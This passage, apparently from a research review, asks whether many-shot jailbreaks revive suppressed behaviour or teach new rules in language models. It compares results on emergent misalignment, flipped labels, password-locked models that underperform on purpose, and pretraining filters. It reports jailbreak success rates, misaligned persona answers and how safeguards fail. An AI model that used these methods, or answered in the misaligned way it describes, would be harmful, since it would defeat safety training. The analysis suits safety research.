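Even there, the empty space may have acted as an implicit instruction to complete the series. On a second set of 35 questions, prompts of this kind produced misaligned answers 53% to 68% of the time, depending on the subject and the layout. Liu and colleagues then placed harmful answers in genuine earlier turns of a conversation, and the rate on those questions was 4.8% for finance and 1.0% for sports. When the user asked the model to continue in the same way, the rates rose to 52.4% and 45.7%. The low rates without that request are a problem for the idea that examples select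 a character, since an assistant's own earlier replies should be the best evidence of its character.

Grok 4.1's results fit that idea somewhat better. When the prompt included the request to continue, it gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time for finance and 19.0% for sports if the bad advice had appeared as its own earlier replies. If the same advice had come from an external tool, the rates were 1.0% and 1.9%. A tool's output is poor evidence about the assistant's character, so it should have less influence. But the source made little difference to Gemini's answers, and Grok might instead have learned not to follow instructions to imitate a tool.

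Several other models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5, showed no gap between assistant-style examples and documents. These trials were small, with 16 questions and 32 answers for each version of the prompt. They would probably have detected an effect as large as Grok's, which was 11 to 13 percentage points in the basic comparison, but could have missed one like the 6 points that Liu and colleagues found for false claims in Kimi K2.5. Broad transfer from a few examples therefore occurs in some models but is not a general property of in-context learning.

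### Selecting a character

If many-shot jailbreaking revives suppressed behavior, the model infers from eight reckless answers what kind of person gave them. Many people in pretraining text give reckless advice, and someone who gives reckless advice about savings may well do the same about friendships. In Marks and colleagues' account, examples that are improbable for the Assistant would shift the model toward a different character from pretraining, and the model would then express that character's views on loneliness and philosophy too.

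This would also explain why documents had so little effect, since an excerpt from someone else's bad advice isn't evidence about the person now answering. It might also explain why eight narrow examples were enough for Gemini, while many more about discrimination failed on Claude 2.0. Anil's examples answered harmful questions, which an overly obedient assistant would also do, whereas Liu's gave dangerous advice to people who had asked for help, which suggests a worse character. But the two studies used very different models and final questions, so character may not be the reason.

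The most suggestive evidence comes from fine-tuning. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes earlier work in which training on archaic bird names moved a model toward a nineteenth-century persona. The names can indicate a period, but they don't contain its other habits and opinions, so the model must have learned those beforehand. If a many-shot prompt worked the same way, the examples would only need to indicate a character, and the model would produce that character's other behavior from what it had already learned.

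Liu and colleagues also replaced the examples with a description of a misaligned persona. With the description, Gemini gave misaligned answers 68.8% of the time for finance and 42.2% for sports, compared with 41.4% and 23.4% with the eight examples in the same experiment. So Gemini could already play such a character without examples to learn from. This doesn't show that it had a suppressed tendency to be misaligned, because any model that can write fiction should be able to play a villain on request, and safety training isn't meant to remove that ability.

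Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and it may leave something out even for fine-tuning. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer a morality questionnaire as 100 different people. GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. Costa and Vicente conclude that harmful fine-tuning makes the model play every character more crudely, as well as shifting the Assistant toward a darker character. A prompt can't damage the weights this way, so fine-tuning results may not carry over to prompts.

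### Inferring a rule from the transcript

On the new-learning reading, the model works out what the example answers have in common and applies it to the next question. A rule such as "recommend the most extreme option" would fit both the investment and sports advice. Applied to a question about loneliness, it would produce roughly what Gemini wrote. It would also explain one of Grok's replies, which recommended executing all criminals regardless of their crimes. The model would have to know from pretraining which options are extreme, but without needing a stored character who prefers them.

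The rule can be narrow or broad, depending on the examples. Essays on discrimination support the rule "defend prejudice", which doesn't apply to a question about deception, while examples from many categories support "answer whatever the user asks". This explains Anil's result as well as the character account does. It may explain the table above better, because labeling the answers as negative examples or case reports is evidence that the model shouldn't follow the rule here. The character account can explain the table in much the same way, since the labels show that the answers are someone else's.

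The two readings differ on what should transfer. If the examples select a character, the model should also show traits that occur alongside similar examples in pretraining text, even if the examples don't imply them. If the model infers a rule, only what follows from the examples should transfer.

### Tests that could separate them

One test would be to put a few hundred of the bird names in a prompt, with no fine-tuning, and then ask about medicine or the role of women. If the model gave nineteenth-century answers, it would have to be drawing on associations in its weights, since no rule about naming birds implies those answers. This would be evidence for stored associations in general, but it would not show that safety training had left a suppressed harmful character in place.

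The reverse test would use a combination of traits that few people in the training data have. For example, the assistant in the prompt might give reckless advice about money and very careful advice about sports. If the model is selecting a reckless character, it should have trouble keeping the sports advice safe, or need many examples to do so. A model that learns a rule should pick up the difference between the subjects fairly easily and apply it to new questions on both.

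Liu and colleagues gave Gemini examples that stated false beliefs but contained no reckless advice. Gemini then gave misaligned answers to the 64 questions 16.4 percentage points more often than when it received the same claims as documents. The falsehoods may have led it to answer as an untrustworthy character. But it may instead have learned a rule such as "give a wrong answer", which could also produce harmful advice when a question asks for advice, so the result doesn't settle the matter.

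Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) seem to test this more directly in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They fine-tuned four models on insecure code, asked them 2,000 questions that people had put to chatbots, and used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each question was from the training data. Misbehavior decreased with distance, with an average rank correlation of −0.75 (−1 would mean that every more distant question got a less harmful answer). When they instead gave the original models eight examples of evil answers in the prompt, the average correlation was +0.43. With an instruction to be evil and no examples, it was −0.08.

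If in-context learning worked like fine-tuning, its effect might also be expected to fade with distance. It didn't, which seems to favor the view that the examples select a character, who would be evil about everything. However, Li and colleagues apparently measured distance from the insecure code in all three cases, while the examples in the prompt were evil answers to ordinary questions. Misbehavior learned from those examples should fade with distance from them, and questions far from code may well be close to the examples. The averages also hide large differences between models. For the eight examples, the correlation was about zero in one model and +0.77 in another, and for the instruction it ranged from −0.66 to +0.69.

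A fairer test would use a narrow set of examples, such as Liu's financial advice, and measure distance from those examples. An effect that declined steadily with distance would favor a learned rule that generalizes imperfectly, while an equally strong effect at all distances would favor a general character. Li and colleagues already have the tools for this test, which would be easy to repeat with more examples.

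### From eight examples to hundreds

Liu's results come from prompts with eight examples, so they may not apply to prompts with hundreds. Eight examples had almost no effect on Claude 2.0's answers to harmful requests, but adding more made harmful answers more common. With the financial advice examples, Gemini instead gave fewer misaligned answers when the prompt had more than eight examples. The rate was about 40% with two, four or eight examples, then fell to 27% with sixteen, 9% with thirty-two and 8% with sixty-four, while refusals became more common.

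Liu and colleagues used only one set of examples for that comparison, so the decline could be due to those particular examples or to the length of the prompt. Gemini may also recognize a long run of bad advice as an attack. Whatever the cause, the power laws from Claude 2.0 don't describe the decline. Open models from the Qwen and Mistral families gave no consistent sign of broad transfer either, including with 128 examples. They mostly refused or became incoherent.

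Anil's experiment with insults is the closest many-shot equivalent of Liu's experiment. Its questions ranged over opera, guitars and cooking, so Claude 2.0 nearly always had to extend the rudeness to a new subject, and with enough examples it usually did. But the examples covered many subjects and showed exactly the behavior that the researchers then counted. A model could match them by learning to be rude, without also becoming reckless or deceitful. Asking the same model for advice after 256 examples of insults would show whether they had changed anything besides its rudeness.

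## Whether prompts can teach rules that contradict or go beyond pretraining

New learning can explain many-shot jailbreaking only if a prompt can teach a model something its weights don't already favor. Harmful examples are a poor way to test this, because nobody knows exactly what a commercial model learned about harm in pretraining. Researchers have mostly used classification tasks instead, where they can invent a rule the model has never encountered or choose one that contradicts what it learned in pretraining. These experiments show that prompts can teach simple new rules. Researchers still disagree about whether a prompt can fully overcome a strong tendency from pretraining, and about whether the process counts as learning.

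### Correct, random and abstract labels

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways a model might use examples in a prompt. Suppose the prompt contains movie reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative". In task recognition, the model infers from the reviews and labels that it should judge sentiment, then relies on what it already knows, without needing to notice which label goes with which review. In task learning, it works out the rule from how the reviews and labels are paired.

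To tell these apart, Pan and colleagues gave models three versions of each prompt:

| Version | Label after a glowing review | Label after a dull review | What above-chance accuracy shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | negative | Recognition, learning or both |
| Random | either, by chance | either, by chance | Recognition |
| Abstract | 1 | 0 | Learning |

The abstract version had no task description and used a newly drawn assignment of numbers to labels for every prompt, so 1 might stand for "negative" in one prompt and something else in the next. As *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) explains for a similar design, pretraining can't help a model guess an arbitrary assignment, so accuracy above chance has to come from the prompt.

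The tests covered 16 data sets and three families of base model, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. With random labels, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance after eight examples, but accuracy stayed roughly flat with more examples or larger models. With abstract labels, small models barely improved with more examples, while large ones improved steeply. After 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with correct ones.

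Many-shot jailbreaking looks more like the second pattern. Its success grows with the number of examples, and the larger Claude 2.0 models needed fewer. If the examples only had to identify a kind of text, a handful might be enough and a larger model might gain little.

This argument deserves only modest weight, though. Nobody had trained Pan's models to avoid judging movie reviews, so their training didn't work against recognizing the task. A safety-trained model starts with a strong bias toward good behavior, and on the Bayesian account it could need hundreds of examples just to recognize that the conversation calls for different behavior.

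The flat line for random labels may also understate recognition. Random labels should make a model that attends to the pairing less confident in its answers, which would hide any improvement in recognizing the task. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) found signs of this in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, where they measured the probabilities models gave to each label as well as accuracy. Random labels worsened the predictions of LLaMA-2 70B, the largest model they tested, on all nine tasks.

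The two abilities seem at least partly separate. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) applied the same three versions to snapshots of open models saved during pretraining. Accuracy with random labels and accuracy with abstract labels often moved in opposite directions from one snapshot to the next, in some models more than half the time.

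Pan and colleagues concede that what they call learning might be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model maps the new labels back onto concepts from pretraining. For example, a model that learns to write 0 after dull reviews still uses its understanding of dullness from pretraining, and learns from the prompt only to link that concept to the digit.

### A worked example with flipped labels

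Abstract labels test whether a prompt can go beyond pretraining. To test whether a prompt can contradict pretraining, researchers swap the labels, so that every glowing review in the prompt is labeled "negative" and every dull one "positive". They score the model's answers against the original labels, so a model that follows the prompt gets a low score.

Suppose a model normally labels 90% of reviews correctly. If it ignores the flipped examples, it still scores 90%. If it follows them perfectly, it scores 10%, because the only reviews it now labels correctly are the ones it misjudged. If it follows the flipped rule on a share f of the reviews and its old habit on the rest, then:

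accuracy = 0.9 × (1 − f) + 0.1 × f

When f is one half, accuracy is 50%, so a score of 50% could mean either that the model is applying each rule half the time or that it is guessing. Only a score well below 50% shows that the model mostly applies the flipped rule.

### Large models, small models and instruction tuning

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), by researchers at Google. When each prompt contained 32 examples with flipped labels, the average accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. By the same arithmetic as above, it followed the flipped rule about 84% of the time. The accuracy of the original GPT-3 models fell no lower than about chance, even for the one with 175 billion parameters. The researchers concluded that only sufficiently large or capable models can override what words mean.

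They also compared Google's PaLM with Flan-PaLM, the same model after instruction tuning. PaLM's accuracy on flipped labels went as low as 31%, whereas Flan-PaLM's never dropped below chance. With the invented labels "foo" and "bar", Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM, by 9.6% at the smallest size. Instruction tuning made the model better at learning a new rule but also more reliant on the usual meanings of words.

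Similarly, safety training raised the intercept of the many-shot curves but did not change the exponent. Both results suggest that training can strengthen a model's starting preference without weakening its ability to learn from examples.

But instruction tuning doesn't always stop models from following flipped labels. OpenAI had also instruction-tuned text-davinci-002, which was the clearest case of a model following them. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes further fine-tuning on tasks with arbitrary labels, which restored much of the ability that instruction tuning had weakened, even though the training data contained no flipped labels. How closely a model follows its prompt over what it learned earlier therefore depends partly on what the developer trains it on, which may be one reason susceptibility to many-shot jailbreaking varies so much.

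Recent evidence suggests that small models can also learn new rules from a prompt, an ability once attributed only to very large ones. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) gave three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters up to twelve sentences with labels such as "foo" and "bar". When they swapped the two labels throughout the prompt, each model switched its answer to match. They also traced the attention heads responsible and found the same types of component in models as small as 0.6 billion parameters. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that models with little more than a billion parameters, including some that do not rely mainly on attention, could learn flipped labels.

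*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the flipped-label test with 16 examples and found that the examples overrode existing behavior more easily in larger models, both before and after instruction tuning.

### Whether the old preference ever disappears

Kossen and colleagues tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models with every number of examples up to the limit of the context window. The models learned to predict flipped labels better than chance, contrary to the claim that small models ignore them. But they remained less certain than with correct labels, and this gap leveled off as examples were added. Kossen and colleagues conclude that examples can't remove the effect of preferences from pretraining.

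This conflicts with the Google result less than it seems to. The Google researchers tested whether models followed the flipped rule most of the time, while Kossen and colleagues tested whether models followed it as fully as an ordinary rule. A model that gives the flipped answer a probability of 80%, however long the prompt, would be consistent with both results.

In the power-law formula, a plateau like this corresponds to a floor, K, greater than zero. Anil and colleagues found little sign of such a plateau on the psychopathy questions, so either the longer prompts overcame the old preference or the preference was weaker to begin with.

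Kossen and colleagues also changed the rule partway through the prompt. After equal numbers of correct and flipped examples, the models favored whichever rule was closer to the final question. Dai and Patel's finding that harmful examples work better at the end of a prompt could reflect the same tendency.

The models in the 2023 study had short context windows, so the plateau might not have lasted with more examples. Agarwal and colleagues, who used hundreds or thousands of examples, reported that many-shot prompts can override biases from pretraining where shorter prompts fail. Their main results came from one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and later work with smaller models has found less support for this.

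Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. On one set of movie reviews, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 92.5% accurate after eight correct examples and 47.4% accurate after eight with flipped labels, which corresponds to following the flipped rule on about 53% of the reviews. Krishna Kumar concludes that small models cannot flip their labels, partly because they never gave an answer that matched both the true label and the flipped one, but no answer could match both because the two labels are always different.

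The accuracy figures are more informative, but they don't establish a limit. On the sentiment tasks, one flipped example lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. Accuracy was still falling when the tests stopped. Each prompt also began with an instruction to classify the review's sentiment, which contradicted the flipped examples.

### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

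Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same data. In one task, Gemma-2 27B had to say whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with "yes" and "no" swapped. The model struggled severely with prompting alone and did much better with fine-tuning. It did best when the two were combined by fine-tuning it on prompts that contained examples.

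The difference was even larger on a task introduced by Agarwal and colleagues, in which the model receives 20 binary digits and must track whether a running count is odd or even. After 100 examples in the prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro got about 20% of the sequences entirely right. Gemma-2 27B struggled to reach 2% after 300. Fine-tuning Gemma on about 100 examples brought it to 100%.

On a set of 23 reasoning tasks, prompting and fine-tuning scored about the same with 30 examples, at 64.6% and 62.6% respectively. With all the available training data, usually 150 examples, fine-tuning rose to 72.6%, while prompting was nearly unchanged at 64.2%.

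These results are evidence against the view that many-shot prompts teach new behavior by acting like fine-tuning. Prompting and fine-tuning may have similar effects with few examples but diverge with many. Gemma-2 and Gemini 1.5 date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can learn from a prompt. The difference between prompting and fine-tuning is more likely than the scores to hold for newer models, but it would need to be tested on them.

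Prompting may also work better for jailbreaks than for arithmetic. To keep a running count, the model has to calculate correctly 20 times in a row, whereas a fluent model can insult the user without learning a new procedure.

### Overriding a habit with an existing ability

A prompt can contradict pretraining without teaching the model anything new. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models edited pictures, such as one of a peacock with three legs. When asked how many legs were visible, the models often answered "2", presumably because birds have two legs. The researchers then added examples in which the answer matched the picture.

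Across five tasks of this kind, 16 examples raised the accuracy of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL by 27.2 percentage points on pictures that defied expectations, but only 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on the unusual pictures and lost 1.6 points on the ordinary ones. Smaller models gained less.

The researchers infer that the models could already count legs and recognize colors, but that their expectations interfered. Examples helped less where the models' visual ability was weak.

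This complicates the case for new learning, because the examples overcame a strong habit by bringing out a different ability already in the weights, which is close to what revival would look like. So if a prompt makes a model abandon its trained politeness, that alone doesn't show that the model learned rudeness from the prompt. Arbitrary labels are better evidence, because the weights contain no link between "foo" and a pleasant evening for the examples to revive.

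Kossen and colleagues built a task from private messages between two of the paper's authors, and asked models to identify who had written each one. The messages could not have been in the pretraining data, so the models could not have already known either person's private writing style. Every model except one small Falcon model did better than chance. The models presumably used a general sense of style from pretraining, but they had to learn from the examples what distinguished these two writers.

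### Whether this counts as learning

Some theorists would still describe most of this as recognition. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, prove that a model can efficiently pick up tasks from examples if its pretraining data is a mixture of such tasks. They conclude that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. Their conclusion depends on that assumption about the pretraining data, which a task built from private messages meets only if "task" is defined as broadly as telling two writers apart.

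de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, starts from a standard definition in computer science. A learner has learned a rule if its error stays low on new cases, including cases drawn from a different distribution than the examples. In-context learning can satisfy this definition in principle, so de Wynter tested how well it does so in practice.

The tests used GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and two open models on nine artificial tasks, such as detecting a pattern in a string of letters or checking a route through a maze. The data contained as little ordinary language as possible, to keep the models from relying on what they already knew. De Wynter deliberately mislabeled 5% of the cases, so a model that had learned the true rule could score at most 95%.

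The best average accuracy across the four models was 94% on the pattern task, but only 63% on solving mazes, 61% on recognizing reversed strings, and 16% on calculating a vending machine's balance. Accuracy usually peaked at 50 to 100 examples. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, accuracy started low but nearly caught up with the original prompts as examples were added, so the models must have been getting much of the rule from the examples. But accuracy fell as the test cases became less like the examples, especially when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a real but fragile form of learning.

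These models are from the GPT-4 era, and de Wynter left out models with built-in reasoning, expecting them to do better, so the exact scores are out of date. The number of examples is more relevant to jailbreaking. If simple artificial rules can take 50 to 100 examples to learn, a model's failure to flip labels with eight examples is weak evidence of what it would do with 256.

A fragile rule is less of a problem for an attacker than for someone who wants a reliable classifier, because the attacker only needs the pattern to extend to one last question and can choose examples that resemble it. When the examples and the question differ more, a fragile rule should often fail, as happened when Anil and colleagues gave Claude 2.0 examples about discrimination and then asked it about deception.

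### From label rules to harmful behavior

Most of these experiments require the model to pair different inputs with different labels. A many-shot jailbreak is simpler because every example shows the same kind of answer, so the model doesn't have to learn when to comply and when to refuse.

The closest classification experiment is in *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026), which gave six base models eight descriptions of animals, all labeled "cat". The models then labeled descriptions of dogs correctly at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples included both labels. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat" and 0% when all eight were. The models didn't need a suppressed tendency to mistake dogs for cats, because eight uniform examples were enough to produce the mistake.

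So hundreds of uniform insults could plausibly produce rudeness in the same way. But Liu's models had at most 8 billion parameters, and most of the tests used base models without a chat format. When Liu put the examples in a chat format for one small instruct model, the effect shrank considerably. GPT-4o seems to have resisted the effect in de Wynter's tests, where examples with only negative labels gave average accuracy at least as high as a normal mixture did. A capable model can evidently avoid continuing a run of identical answers.

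Label experiments also differ from jailbreaks in what the prompt has to override. Flipped labels contradict pretraining, where the model learned what "negative" means from an enormous amount of text. Insults are common in internet text, so a prompt that elicits them contradicts only what the model learned after pretraining. A model that can't follow flipped labels might therefore still be easy to prompt into insulting people. If so, the most likely reason would be that pretraining had already prepared it to insult people, which is the revival explanation.

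The answers also differ, since a label is one word, whereas a harmful answer can run to several paragraphs and may require facts that no example supplies. Kossen and colleagues expect their results to apply to longer answers, but they didn't test any, and their models were not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Safety training also targets harmful content specifically, so a model may not copy a harmful pattern even if it copies harmless ones, as Llama-3.1-8B did with the "Answer:" label.

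How quickly a model learns a behavior might be better evidence of whether the behavior is new than the fact that the model can learn it. Kossen and colleagues found that models learned ordinary labels fastest, arbitrary ones more slowly and flipped ones most slowly. Researchers could test behavior the same way by counting how many examples a base model needs before it reliably insults users and how many it needs to adopt an invented style of reply. If insults needed far fewer examples, that would suggest the model was drawing on something it had already learned. The invented style would have to be about as complicated as an insult, because a habit such as ending every reply with the name of a vegetable may be easier to copy.

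## Models whose training history is known

If a model learns to insult users from fewer examples than it needs for an invented style of reply, pretraining has probably made insults easier for it to learn. For commercial models this is a guess, because outsiders rarely know what was in the training data. Some researchers have therefore built models with a known history, either by suppressing a behavior they knew the model had or by keeping the behavior out of the training data. In small models, examples in a prompt seem to bring back suppressed behavior. But hardly anyone has tested such prompts on matching models that differ in whether they previously learned the behavior, and the one small comparison that comes close found the opposite of what we would expect from revival.

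### Five sources of text, then only one

Arora and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial language of the kind Xie and colleagues had devised. The text came in equal amounts from five sources, each a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a symbol at each step. The networks used the GPT-2 design and had about 8 million to 114 million parameters. To test in-context learning, the researchers filled a prompt with short sequences from a single source and measured the probability the network assigned to each sequence's correct final symbol.

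Because the five sources were equally common, the correct prior for each was 20%. The priors that Arora and colleagues estimated from the curves were noisy but roughly equal, which supports the method. They couldn't make this check for Llama 3.1, because they didn't know its true prior. The Bayesian law also did better here than on commercial models. When the researchers fitted each formula to the first 5% of a curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law's average error was 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law and 0.081 for the logistic curve.

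They then fine-tuned each network on text from only one of the five sources. In the analogy to safety training, this favored source represents good behavior and the other four represent behavior the developer wants to suppress. The amount of fine-tuning data ranged from 1% to 100% of the data in five passes through the pretraining text. Smaller amounts moved the prior strongly toward the favored source but left the network's knowledge of the others mostly intact, so examples in the prompt could still bring those sources back. Larger amounts damaged that knowledge too. The prior shifted abruptly once fine-tuning passed a threshold, which was higher for larger networks.

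A hypothetical case shows how the two kinds of change differ. Suppose a network gives the correct symbol a probability of 0.8 when it follows the right source and 0.2 otherwise. Each example in the prompt then multiplies the odds of the right source by four, so a prior of 20% reaches even odds after one example. If fine-tuning lowers only the prior, to 0.1%, the network needs five examples to reach even odds, but its probability of a correct symbol still approaches 0.8 as the prompt grows. If fine-tuning also lowers the 0.8 to 0.4, each example only doubles the odds, so the network needs ten examples to reach even odds, and its probability of a correct symbol never rises above 0.4, however long the prompt is.

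Preference training did more damage, Arora and colleagues found. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to favor one over the other. In each pair, the better response came from the favored source and the worse one from one of the other four. Even with a tenth as much data as in the first experiment, this changed the network's knowledge of all five sources, including the favored one. The researchers attribute this to a known weakness of the method, which rewards only the gap between the two responses' probabilities, so both probabilities can fall. All four formulas also fit the curves less well as training went on, so the estimates of prior and knowledge are less trustworthy.

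The other four sources probably returned after light fine-tuning because the prompt revived them. Xie and colleagues had found that networks of this kind could not learn five new sources from examples in the prompt. If a network can't learn an unfamiliar source this way, it must recover a familiar one from what its weights already hold. Repeating the test with new sources on the fine-tuned networks would have been useful, since fine-tuning might have changed what they could learn.

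The heavier fine-tuning matters just as much for the general question, because it shows that training after pretraining can do more than lower a prior. Commercial instruction tuning may well be light, as Arora and colleagues suspect. But their largest network was thousands of times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, and they acknowledge that findings on the artificial language are not guaranteed to carry over to real models. Their fine-tuning also contained nothing like a refusal. It gave the network more text from one source, whereas safety training teaches a model how to respond to a certain kind of request.

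The OLMo models allow a rough check at a larger scale because their developers release checkpoints from successive stages of training. In Dai and Patel's tests, harmless examples increased harmful compliance before direct preference optimization but not after it, so that stage had changed how the model used the examples in its prompt. A lower prior alone wouldn't obviously do that, so the result fits the finding that preference training changes more than supervised training does, although the two experiments measured quite different things.

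### Abilities behind a password

Researchers usually can't be sure whether any of a suppressed behavior remains in a model. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Because the password brings out the hidden ability, they could be certain it was still there when they tried to recover it without the password.

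Fine-tuning on a single good solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics. One solved problem is too little to teach a model to program, so the training must have uncovered an ability that the model already had. Fine-tuning on one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others.

Prompts with examples seem to have worked less well than fine-tuning, although Greenblatt and colleagues tested them only in passing. They used MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions. Every prompt included one question with its correct answer, and the researchers trained the locked model to answer badly anyway. They report that such prompting was sometimes not enough to recover the hidden performance, while fine-tuning usually was, though on MMLU it took a few hundred examples.

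This is weak evidence about many-shot prompts. One example is far fewer than 256, and the researchers had trained the model to ignore it, which made prompting look worse than it otherwise might. On the other hand, they had made no special effort to protect the models against jailbreaks, so they call the models a poor fit for testing prompts. Testing long prompts on a password-locked model trained to resist short ones would be more informative.

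Their definition of a hidden ability is still useful. They suggest that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and that a prompt is unreasonable if it effectively provides the ability. Asking a model to translate like a professional would be a fair test of its French, but not if the prompt included a French dictionary. Many-shot prompts are somewhere in between. Example answers about fraud supply no facts for a question on another topic, but a few hundred example insults are something like a dictionary of insults.

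How a developer suppresses an ability also affects how easily it returns. In a separate test, Greenblatt and colleagues trained tiny networks to apply sequences of simple functions to digits. Some networks learned the password rule from the start of training, while others learned all the functions first and the password rule afterward. The networks that learned the rule from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock. Ordinary safety training resembles the case where the rule was learned afterward, since it comes after pretraining.

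Arora and colleagues also cite Xhonneux and colleagues (2024) as evidence that in-context learning can make a model relearn behavior that fine-tuning had suppressed. Showing that the behavior was revived rather than newly taught would still require a comparison with a model that never had it.

### Knowledge that was never there

The best-known models of this second type come from *Deep Ignorance*, which trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on ordinary data and others on the same data without documents related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. All the models trained on the same number of tokens and did about equally well on unrelated subjects. *Deep Ignorance* tested for the missing knowledge with multiple-choice questions about harmless biology that experts consider a reasonable proxy for dangerous biology, discarding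 questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the rest, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered models 34% to 35%, compared with 25% for guessing. When the prompt did not list the options, the filtered models did no better than chance.

The researchers then put 16 other questions, with correct answers, in the prompt, but the filtered models still performed worse than the unfiltered one. This result from a matched pair of models supports the reasoning in the lock-picking case that examples can't supply facts they don't contain.

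The same study compared missing knowledge with suppressed knowledge. The researchers took the unfiltered model and applied circuit breaking, a form of fine-tuning that scrambles a network's internal processing of harmful material. At first this suppressed the biology knowledge about as well as filtering had. They then fine-tuned both the circuit-broken and the filtered models on unrelated Wikipedia text. The protection from circuit breaking quickly failed, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. Since the Wikipedia text did not teach the missing biology, the knowledge that returned must still have been in the circuit-broken model's weights. This is a clear case of revival, although retraining caused it, not a prompt.

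Filtered models could relearn the subject if the researchers trained them on it directly, but only slowly. They showed substantial resistance through 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The contrast with the password-locked models, which often needed one example, gives a rough idea of how differently hidden and missing abilities behave. (The tasks were different, so the ratio itself means little.)

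A prompt can also supply the missing facts. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions based on abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models then did well. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) had predicted this from a conceptual argument, without running an experiment. They imagine a model whose developer has removed all its knowledge of tigers. The model still has the concepts of a cat, stripes and large size, which the developer can't remove without also damaging its knowledge of zebras. A user can therefore define a tiger in the prompt, and the model can reason about tigers again. They stress that this would work even if the model's training data had never included tigers.

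*Deep Ignorance* provides much less evidence about models' willingness to answer than about their knowledge, because its main models had no formal instruction tuning and so had not learned to refuse.

### A tendency that was filtered out

An appendix to *Deep Ignorance* does test willingness, using models from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025). Maini, Goyal and colleagues built classifiers that score web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5. They used the scores to remove harmful text from pretraining data, rewrite it with explanations of the harm, or turn it into conversations in which an assistant refuses. Together with other measures, this cut the rate of successful attacks on their model from 38.8% to 8.4%.

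In an appendix, *Deep Ignorance* compares two of these models, both instruction-tuned with 1.7 billion parameters. Their developers had pretrained one on ordinary data and the other on data without the toxic and harmful text. The paper tested both with prompts containing examples of a model complying with harmful requests, and GPT-4o graded the answers to 250 further requests. The paper also tested both models after fine-tuning on 3,900 harmful examples. Averaged over several versions of each model with different added defenses, the filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning but substantially more vulnerable to the example prompts.

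A model trained on much less toxic text was easier to jailbreak, which is a problem for the simplest version of the revival explanation. If the examples worked by bringing back harmful behavior learned from toxic text, that model should have been harder to jailbreak. The team concludes that filtering defends well against precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but poorly against tendencies such as toxicity or trying to comply with harmful requests.

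I would not put too much weight on one pair of small models, though, and the result doesn't establish that many-shot jailbreaking teaches new behavior either. The behavior that came back may have been ordinary helpfulness, which both models learned from instruction tuning and which no toxicity filter would remove. The filtered model may also have started with weaker defenses.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for weaker defenses. The researchers pretrained a series of models with about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%. Models trained on more 4chan text were initially more toxic, but their toxicity was also easier to reduce by adjusting their internal activity as they generated text. Up to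 a point, they were less toxic after this adjustment than models trained on less 4chan text.

This is probably because a model needs a clear concept of toxicity to avoid it. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from each model's internal activity, and the classifiers were more accurate on the model trained on the forum. If safety training relies on the same concept, it may not work as well on a filtered model. Fewer examples would then overcome the filtered model's defenses, even if it learned from them no faster than the unfiltered model.

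It is also hard to know when a tendency is absent. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained image generators on collections in which a filter had labeled no image unsafe. All of them still produced some unsafe images, regardless of the filter used, and the rate was 23.1% for a model trained on real rather than synthetic images. The filters may share some blind spots, but the models may also have assembled unsafe images from harmless parts. Rudeness would be even harder to remove from text. A filter might catch every transcript of an assistant insulting a user and still leave quarrels in novels, harsh film reviews and advice on dealing with rude customers. A model could learn about insults from these and about assistants from other text, then combine the two.

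### The comparison that would settle more

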